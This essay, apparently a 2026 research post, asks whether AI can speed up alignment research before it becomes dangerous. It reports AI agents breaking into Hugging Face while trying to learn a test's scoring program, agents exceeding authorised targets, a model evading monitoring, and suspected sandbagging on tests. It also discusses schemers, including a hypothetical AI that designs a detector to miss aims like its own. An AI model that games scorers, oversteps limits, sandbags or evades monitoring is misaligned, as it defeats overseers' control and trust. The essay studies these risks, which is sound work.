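The law helps explain why the same AI might speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that judgement takes up 10% of capabilities research and 40% of alignment research, and AI does everything else instantly. Capabilities research becomes ten times faster and alignment research only 2.5 times faster. By the formula for the window, *w* × *a*/*c*, a two-year gap would then yield only six months' worth of alignment research. Even modest help with judgement could therefore be very valuable. If AI also made the judgement in alignment research twice as fast, alignment research would become five times faster and the same gap would yield a year's worth.

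Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same when part of it becomes faster. In practice, researchers might run more experiments instead of thinking as hard about which to run. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did roughly this, and they performed as well without human ideas as with them. But this works only if somebody can tell which experiments have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run plenty of experiments but gained little from them because they drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

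AI has probably reached the lower edge of the window for empirical research where good benchmarks already exist and each attempt takes few resources. It has not reached that point for open-ended projects, at least when agents work alone. It is harder to say how much agents speed up projects that people direct. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to be slower than its coding and experiment figures suggest. This evidence doesn't establish the threefold speed-up that Greenblatt and Larsen use to mark initial transformative AI.

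### Conceptual research

In March 2026, David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, had predicted something like this split in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He forecast that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and thought the bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions. For example, researchers need to define deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that only pretends to be aligned) precisely enough to write a test for it, and then be confident that the test measures the right thing.

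An AI can suggest 20 possible definitions, but Africa thought a person would still have to choose between them. He guessed that AI would make this kind of work about twice as fast, with no dramatic improvement for 18 months. He expected choosing research directions to be the last thing AI automates. He admitted that there was very little quantitative evidence on how well AI can turn vague worries into precise questions.

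Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests how well models judge AI safety research. Mowshowitz reports that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores have been falling over time, and some are now worse than chance. The models with those scores must be systematically disagreeing with the answer key. Mowshowitz suggests that they may have a different research philosophy. If so, the benchmark has the same problem as conceptual research, where people don't agree on the right answers.

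OpenAI's staff also credit people with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers who worked on safety monitoring for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra attributed every idea they named to a person. This may be starting to change elsewhere in the company. One researcher working on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights, and another said that their own idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

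Conceptual research also includes judging from a body of evidence whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this judgment can easily be wrong even when every individual result is correct. Suppose five tests find no sign of scheming, and each has a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five would miss one is only 0.001%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, so having them design more tests may add less evidence than it appears to.

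Carlsmith sees some hope because the difficulty of evaluating some kinds of work also limits many profitable uses of AI, which gives companies a reason to solve the problem. But he worries that they may solve it too late to help with alignment. AI has not yet reached the lower edge of the window for choosing research directions or judging whether a model is safe. If Africa's guess is right, it might barely reach that edge for making questions precise, provided that a twofold speed-up counts as substantial.

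### Direct work on particular models

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on the kind of model that companies release. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

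This is impressive for 60 hours' work, and it resembles what plans for automated alignment need, which is a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and people had already chosen the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training has to deal with much more than those. The early version Sonnet started with had also already had some training on alignment-related data.

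Cotton-Barratt points out that people may be better at training aligned models than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, an AI that optimized for the best available alignment score could produce a less aligned model than developers who followed their own judgement.

AI is therefore probably just capable enough now to help correct faults that developers already know how to measure. There is no comparable evidence that it can find faults developers don't know about. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and observing them reliably could take many such runs. An AI that can now test 50 solutions in 60 hours would then test far fewer in the same time, which is one reason Chen and colleagues worry that alignment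 may improve more slowly than capabilities.

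## The argument that useful AI would already be dangerous

AI can't yet do the conceptual part of alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that by the time it can, it will be too dangerous to use. If he is right, there is no window for the research that matters most. His case draws on his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI's *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It comes down to four premises:

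1. Aligning superintelligence takes original conceptual work at or above the level of the best human researchers.
2. An AI that can do such work can also plan in general, and can model and deceive people.
3. An AI with those abilities can defeat the countermeasures people have.
4. People cannot check such work well enough to use it when it comes from an AI they do not trust.

The first three premises imply that AI capable of the decisive research would already be past the point where misalignment is catastrophically dangerous. The fourth adds that even if the countermeasures held, people could not rely on the research. So anyone who thinks this window exists has to reject either premise 1, or both premise 4 and one of premises 2 and 3.

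The argument has two routes to its conclusion, so it does not need all four premises to be true. If the premises are independent and each is 80% likely, there is a 74% chance that at least one route holds, compared with a 41% chance that all four premises are true. If each is 50% likely, the figures are 31% and 6%.

Even if the argument is right, AI could still help with easier research, such as running experiments, before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky doesn't think that would save anyone. He compares building such an AI to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

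### Whether alignment takes genius

Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work. On this view, people lack ideas more than labour. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares the problem to digging. If the ground is all sand, enough shovels will do the job, but if there is bedrock under the sand, no amount of human-level AI labour will help. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment and, if honest, would tell its developers so. They say it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses.

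One reply is that nobody has to align superintelligence in one step. In 2022 Jan Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, an AI just good enough at alignment research to help align something better. Carlsmith interprets this as AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike's team at OpenAI gave itself four years to build such an AI and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar path using AI agents that resemble emulations of the most trustworthy and competent people alive. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor.

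Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP, an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top experts, is at least as promising as people doing all the work. An aligned superintelligence could do this research safely, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If no amount of research at the level of top experts is enough, people working without AI help will fail too. People could then refuse to build superintelligence or try to enhance human minds. MIRI's leaders can accept this conclusion, since they already favour enhancing human minds. But as Carlsmith points out, they would need to explain why enhanced people would succeed where an alignment MVP would not.

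Critics of the step-by-step plan worry that errors will build up. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* compares a chain of AIs aligning AIs to a game of telephone, in which each player passes on the last player's mistakes. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. The comparison is a little unfair because researchers, unlike telephone players, could keep checking later models against what they originally wanted, and each generation of models would provide more labour for that checking.

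But they can only repair the errors they see, and Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in more capable systems. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence, around half of the problems will first show up after AIs have started faking good behavior. The steps would then differ greatly in difficulty. So the reply refutes premise 1 as stated, but not the weaker premise that at least one step may need an idea that no AI below that step can supply.

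### Whether useful abilities come with dangerous ones

MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A year-long research project keeps going wrong in ways nobody planned for, and an AI can finish it only by foreseeing obstacles, working round them and persisting. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its tactics whenever its opponent blocks it but always playing to win. An AI this persistent may treat people who interfere as one more obstacle. MIRI concludes that developers can't remove the dangerous machinery, because the AI's useful work depends on it. Yudkowsky argues similarly about skills, saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones.

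Alignment research looks like a field where useful AI would be dangerous, because it involves human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help an AI outwit its overseers. An AI that designs a test for deception has to work out how a deceptive AI would pass it. Carlsmith agrees that these topics are more dangerous than those of a narrower science, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because the internet text used to train models already covers them.

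However, AI systems can have some abilities without others, at least when they are weak. MIRI itself expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Premise 2 therefore has to be a claim about AI near the top of the human range, not about intelligence in general, and the skills of current models are only indirect evidence about that.

A lot of AI's usefulness also comes from quantity and speed. One AI might design an experiment, a second run it and a third analyse the results, each working for an hour or two. Carlsmith notes that a field can have a long-term goal even if no single system in it has one. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected early transformative AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first alongside many people.

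Somebody still has to decide what the small tasks are. A person can do this for most experiments, but it is much less clear that anybody can divide the search for a new idea into hour-long pieces. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however they split up the job. And an AI that keeps track of a whole problem for months fits MIRI's description fairly well. Premise 2 is therefore weak for research that people can break up, but it may still hold for the conceptual work in premise 1.

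### Whether such an AI could defeat people's defences

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could beat people by using facts about human minds that they don't know. People might read its plan and still not see why it would work. A thirteenth-century engineer shown the design of an air conditioner would likewise not see why cold air came out, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky also expects that AIs set to watch one another will eventually cooperate instead. And people can't learn from the worst failures, because the first AI able to kill everyone is also the first real test of whether such an AI will do so.

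Both sides agree on some of this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that once an AI becomes more powerful than humans, its options expand radically, including ways to hide its actions.

But the air conditioner example illustrates an advantage of several centuries, whereas an alignment MVP needs only to match today's best researchers. Unlike prison guards, its overseers could choose what it sees, replay the same situation a thousand times, compare its copies and delete it. However, it could run as thousands of copies that outnumber its overseers and work faster than they do. MIRI also doubts that AI will stay near human level for long. Within a year, Go AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go may be a poor guide to research, because it has a clear winner and allows unlimited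 practice.

How dangerous an AI is depends on its motives as well as people's defences. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He found it plausible that the first AIs capable of top-level alignment research wouldn't be schemers either, if developers built them soon and in similar ways. In that case, the plan to use AI for alignment research could still work, but this wouldn't show that the window exists, because good motives don't count as a countermeasure. People using an AI that could defeat their defences would still be relying on its motives.

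Yudkowsky objects that nobody can safely test that bet. Carlsmith answers that people often predict behaviour they have never tested. For example, before handing Bob a butcher knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. The general point about evidence is fair, but the example makes it look stronger than it is, because confidence in Bob comes partly from long experience of other people with knives, and nobody has experience of AIs that could seize power.

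Carlsmith also considers using AIs that are scheming. People would have to block the AI's dangerous options, stop it from holding back its best work, and check everything it produced. Whether this could work depends on how well they could do the checking. Carlsmith calls the approach scary and says that developers heading toward it should first look for another plan.

### Whether people could check the work

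Yudkowsky thinks that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in the relevant field. He thinks a plan worth having would rely on things they don't know. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also says effective altruists failed for ten years to settle whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, although both men were honest. He expects them to do worse with AIs that may be lying.

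Christiano disagreed in his 2022 reply, writing that checking a result is much easier than producing it in practically every area of research and development. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of checking depends on the kind of work. Checking is easiest when the aim is to improve a number. It is harder in ordinary science, but experiments and failed predictions expose many mistakes, and mathematicians are good at checking proofs. Conceptual work is the hardest to check, and people in comparable fields such as philosophy go on disagreeing. Premise 4 is therefore probably false for the experimental part of alignment research.

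Proofs help less than they seem to, because someone still has to judge whether their definitions are right. Suppose an AI proves that a system never deceives its operator, but defines deception as stating something false. A mathematician could confirm that the proof is correct, and the system could still mislead its operator with carefully chosen true statements.

Whether a review is good enough also depends on who did the work. An employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer hid on purpose. It can still be good enough if the employer has other reasons to think the programmer is honest. Carlsmith notes that people usually have such reasons to trust one another but may lack them for an AI.

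*Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* replies that if people couldn't adequately check human safety work even with plenty of time, a long pause would fail too. But researchers during a pause would mostly be trying to get things right, so their colleagues would have to catch only honest errors. This weakens the reply, because someone can consistently trust a pause and not trust an AI.

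Carlsmith's main hope is that AI can do a huge amount of checkable research on how to check the rest. He suggests several experiments:

- Physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent string-theory results that the AI has never seen. Specialists already know the answers, so they can tell whether the physicists' way of checking the AI works.
- Researchers plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people spot them.
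- Researchers train an AI on physics problems of the easiest level and see how it does on the next level. This gives some evidence about a third level, which nobody can mark.

These experiments could reveal a lot about an AI that isn't trying to distort the results. A scheming AI could help honestly wherever it suspected that people knew the answer, and sabotage its work only where it suspected they didn't. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for AIs that scheme than for AIs that merely make mistakes.

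### The chicken-and-egg objection

In short, the argument is that people need a trustworthy AI to solve alignment, and need to solve alignment to get a trustworthy AI. *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* separates the claim that an AI intelligent enough to be truly dangerous is also intelligent enough to do alignment research from the claim that people can use such an AI safely if they build it before the research is done. The two are often confused. The first is true, as Yudkowsky has said many times, but the second is an open question.

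Carlsmith adds that an AI that took control would probably have to solve alignment itself at some point, to make sure that its successors shared its aims. He infers that somebody will probably have an AI capable of alignment research for at least a while before anyone loses control. People would still need to be able to trust that AI with the research.

The problem is circular only if the first AI used for alignment research needs as much trust as the last one. Carlsmith thinks people can build trust in stages, starting with experiments they can check, using the results to get better at detecting and preventing scheming, and then relying on AI for work that is slightly harder to check. He compares this to physics, where people wouldn't need to make great discoveries themselves to build an AI that could make them.

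The comparison is imperfect because experiments can show that an AI is bad at physics, whereas people need conceptual judgement to tell whether an AI is good at conceptual work. Carlsmith is only cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without a major conceptual advance, and he accepts that the case for trusting it would be partly conceptual. If that is the only conceptual work needed, people could perhaps do most of it themselves, but if the early stages need much more, they would again need help from a trustworthy AI in order to build one.

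### Wrong research that nobody catches

Research from an AI with no hidden aims can still be worthless. Alignment researcher Abram Demski worries about "slop", work that looks plausible but is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about tasks that are hard to supervise. This concern doesn't depend on premises 2 or 3, because the danger comes from people believing the AI, even if it can't threaten anyone.

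Carlsmith describes three ways this could happen. The AI might flatter the reviewers' existing views, cheat in a way that earns a good score, or produce work that leaves them with no idea what to think. Training can make the first two worse. If developers reward research that reviewers like, the AI learns to produce that kind of research, which is good only to the extent that reviewers can tell good research from bad.

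An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 experimental papers, of which 100 are seriously wrong. If reviewers reject 90% of the wrong papers and 10% of the sound ones, they accept 820 papers, of which about 1% are wrong. Suppose it also writes 1,000 conceptual papers, of which 400 are wrong. If reviewers reject only 50% of the wrong papers and 20% of the sound ones, they accept 680 papers, of which about 29% are wrong.

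If the case for a model's safety depends on ten accepted papers all being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 88% in the experimental field and 3% in the conceptual one.

Capabilities research has slop too, but it usually does less harm there, because a bad idea leads to a failed training run and the researchers try again. A bad idea about alignment could pass every test until the model is powerful enough for the flaw to matter. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that the more of the work people give to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether any of it is succeeding. Slop may therefore make the research speed-up look much larger than it is. A laboratory could think its AI was well above the capability level needed to help with conceptual work when it was still below it.

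Slop is at least easier to measure than sabotage. Researchers can plant errors in a batch of papers and count how many the reviewers find. If the AI isn't trying to hide its mistakes and the planted errors resemble the real ones, that count is a reasonable guide to how many real errors get through.

### A test for hidden aims

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it has hidden aims. It asks an older AI to devise a test. The older AI trains hidden aims into 20 of 40 small models, then builds a detector that reads the models' internal activity. On a fresh set of 40 models made in the same way, the detector flags 19 of the 20 with hidden aims and only one of the 20 without. The company then runs the detector on the new model, and the detector does not flag it.

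If the company had thought there was a 20% chance of hidden aims, this result seems to cut it to about 1.3%. But every figure in the calculation comes from models that were deliberately given hidden aims. Giving a model an aim takes extra training, and the detector may have learned to spot traces of that training instead of the aims themselves. It would then pass nearly any model without that training, whatever the model's aims. If there is a 50% chance that the detector has this flaw, the chance of hidden aims after a pass is about 12%.

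No one has lied in this story, and a reviewer who reran the experiment would get the same results. A good reviewer might suggest giving the 20 ordinary models extra training on something harmless, to see whether the detector flags them too. That would fix this particular flaw. The company could also have a separate team hide aims using methods the older AI doesn't know about. Carlsmith cites a similar 2025 experiment, in which Marks and colleagues tested whether different auditing techniques could find hidden objectives in language models.

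The detector could pass all of these checks and still miss aims that arise by accident in a large model, because those may look nothing like the aims that people plant in small ones. To settle this by experiment, the company would need large models that it already knew had developed hidden aims by accident. It has none, so someone has to judge how similar the two cases are, which is a conceptual question.

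Now suppose the older AI is scheming. It could look for a detector that catches planted aims but misses aims like its own, especially if the new model is likely to share them. The reviewers would see the same impressive scores and would have to find a flaw that the older AI had chosen because they were likely to miss it.

Even a good detector can mislead a company that retrains a failing new model and tests it again until it passes. If the retraining never changes the model's hidden aims, and each test independently has a 5% chance of missing them, the model has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Yudkowsky warns that training directly against a detector is worse, because it partly teaches the model to have thoughts that are harder to detect. Carlsmith agrees that this is a danger but thinks it is much smaller if the company uses the detector only as a final check and never for training.

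### Which premises evidence can settle

Premise 2 is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure both research ability and skill at deception in every new model. If models became excellent at conceptual research while remaining poor at deceiving people, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Finding both skills together would support it, although developers might still be able to train a model to have the research ability without the skill at deception.

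Experiments can partly settle premise 4 by measuring how often reviewers catch honest mistakes and whether AI help improves that rate. But they can't show how reviewers would do against an AI that recognised the experiment and behaved well until it ended.

A company can test premise 3 by telling a model to break out of its controls and seeing whether it succeeds. As with other tests for dangerous abilities, a success would be stronger evidence than a failure, and the company can't safely run the test on an AI that might escape.

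Premise 1 is the hardest to test. Alignment methods that keep working from one generation of models to the next would seem to be evidence against it, and Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to somewhat larger models. But Yudkowsky expects the serious failures to come later, at dangerous levels of ability, so he would also expect successes at this stage. These successes would be stronger evidence against the premise if he and MIRI said in advance how capable a model has to be before they expect the methods to fail.

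## Whether research skill has arrived before dangerous capability

OpenAI began treating its models as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, but it did not release a model that it rated as highly capable of improving AI until November. This is the wrong order for anyone who hopes to use AI for alignment research. But OpenAI sets each threshold separately, so the gap might only mean that one is stricter than the other. Better evidence comes from tests of what models can do and from several incidents in 2026 in which agents attacked real systems.

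### Research and software skills

METR's series of time horizons is the longest record of research-related ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them so it knows how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results.

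The curve has roughly the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. If *b* stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, and METR does find that their trends are very similar.

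The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon 3.3 times longer after a year, while doubling every 89 days makes it 17 times longer. The 89-day figure is a little uncertain, partly because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations about five weeks later.

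METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best models. In May 2026 it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has too few long ones.

A long horizon is also weaker evidence of research skill than it seems. METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, a longer horizon is evidence of hacking skill as well as research skill.

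OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement are closer to research. One test contains 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. Six of the tasks are small pieces of alignment research, because the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. In another test, a model tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model on one chip. The best human solution cuts that time by 72%. OpenAI notes that success at this would not show that a model could design and run the training of a leading model.

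In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra was still below its High threshold for self-improvement. Two months later, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls the new model's gain on the small-model training test a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help with a task to being very helpful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released at about the same time, is roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra on an index of general capability by Epoch, a research organisation.

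In June, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, with only high-level input from people, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Like OpenAI's tests, this project had a clear measure of success.

Outsiders have had less chance to check these claims than claims about danger. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

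### Hacking skills

Hacking ability has grown at least as sharply. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden code. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs harder tests. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. At that time, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

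AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which it expected to withstand attacks for at least a few months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian, gives an average of 15 hours and $168 per attempt, or about $2,000 for all 12. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while OpenAI's earlier models had never succeeded.

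AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and it had no security staff watching for intruders, so nobody knows whether the model could have avoided detection. AISI still thinks the test probably understates what the model can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the network was probably better defended than many real ones.

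Models can also find new flaws in real software with little help. OpenAI's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. OpenAI also tested whether models could break software similar to some of the outer layers of its own containment. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't rely on those layers alone, but the result matters for where the window ends, because the countermeasures that contain an AI are themselves software.

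The best defences have held so far. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra and Sol 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. GPT-6.2 Astra still left the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But it did better on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, running code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

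### The official danger thresholds

OpenAI's highest danger level is Critical, one above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target without human help.

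OpenAI first applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to a programming model, GPT-5.3 Codex, in February 2026. In March it extended them to a general-purpose model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It confirmed that Astra had on 1 September, about seven months after it first applied the High safeguards.

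A model can be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still fail against the best defences. OpenAI based the rating partly on its experts' work with a protected browser and operating system, whereas Irregular saw no success against fully protected targets. Both findings can be right, because "protected" targets vary widely in how well they are defended.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level covers models that could help a novice produce a known pathogen, and its Critical level covers those that could help an expert create a new one. ChatGPT Agent reached High in July 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra is still at that level, though OpenAI is beginning to prepare for Critical. OpenAI's own tests show little improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed.

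Anthropic similarly divides the same risk into two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

The table puts the main dates side by side.

| Date | Research and software | Danger |
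|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | ChatGPT Agent reaches High in biology |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements | GPT-5 scores 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise |
| November 2025 | | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity |
| April to May 2026 | Mythos Preview reaches the limit of METR's tasks | Mythos Preview completes AISI's 32-step break-in |
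| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 is below High in self-improvement | GPT-5.6 is High in cybersecurity and biology; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 78% on research bugs but is still below High in self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology |

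The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In the table, software and hacking skills appear to have risen together. The clearest gap is between OpenAI's cyber and self-improvement ratings, and part of that gap comes from how the company assigns them. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity, so the February cyber rating may have come earlier than the evidence required. If OpenAI had rated Astra High in self-improvement based on its scores, the two High ratings would have been seven months apart instead of nine.

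A more important problem is that the tests in the research column all have clear scores, and none of them measures judgement, such as choosing a research direction or deciding whether a model is safe. Judgement would need a separate row, and there are no results yet to put in it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

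Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own test. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

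OpenAI tested its safeguards again after the attack and concluded that those in its products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the weak point was how the company ran its tests. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer has to test a model before knowing how dangerous it is, and needs to switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability.

AISI had a similar problem when it told agents to break into three connected simulated networks. It named several systems that were out of bounds and gave the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but it later identified 19 events in which agents appear to have gone beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cyber filters, and that the rest involved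 another company's models. Anthropic has separately disclosed that its models breached three organisations during security tests. UNIAN also lists Australia's health ministry and US government websites among the real systems that AI agents attacked in 2026.

These incidents provide evidence of autonomy that ordinary tests can't, because the simulated networks in those tests are built so that a break-in is possible. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had prepared for them, without human guidance. The attack also fits MIRI's argument that an AI persistent enough to finish a long project will tend to work round whatever limits it. The agents had the narrow goal of getting a good score, and they still broke through another company's defences to pursue it.

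Later models may be better behaved. In an OpenAI test that drew on the attack on Hugging Face, Astra never went beyond its authorised target. But OpenAI saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done.

### Whether the order is unfavourable

The pessimistic reading is that dangerous capability arrived before research skill. By September 2026, AI could work for more than a day without any human ideas, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a protected browser. There is no comparable evidence that it can tell a promising research direction from a poor one. When agents tried open-ended research that summer, they did the engineering well, but reviewers rejected both of their papers. On this reading, AI can attack real systems before it can help with conceptual alignment research.

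Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%. He stresses that any such number is subjective, because there is no model or past cases to base it on.

On the optimistic reading, these systems have done limited damage and people can still use them. OpenAI decided its safeguards were good enough to release Astra even though the model was Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If such measures work, a company can get most of a model's usefulness for research without giving everyone its most dangerous skills.

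The lack of serious damage is weak evidence for this reading. If each incident like these had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent incidents without one. Several of the real incidents had similar causes, which makes the evidence weaker still. The agents at Hugging Face were also trying to understand a scoring program, and they might have done far more harm with the same skills if that had been their goal.

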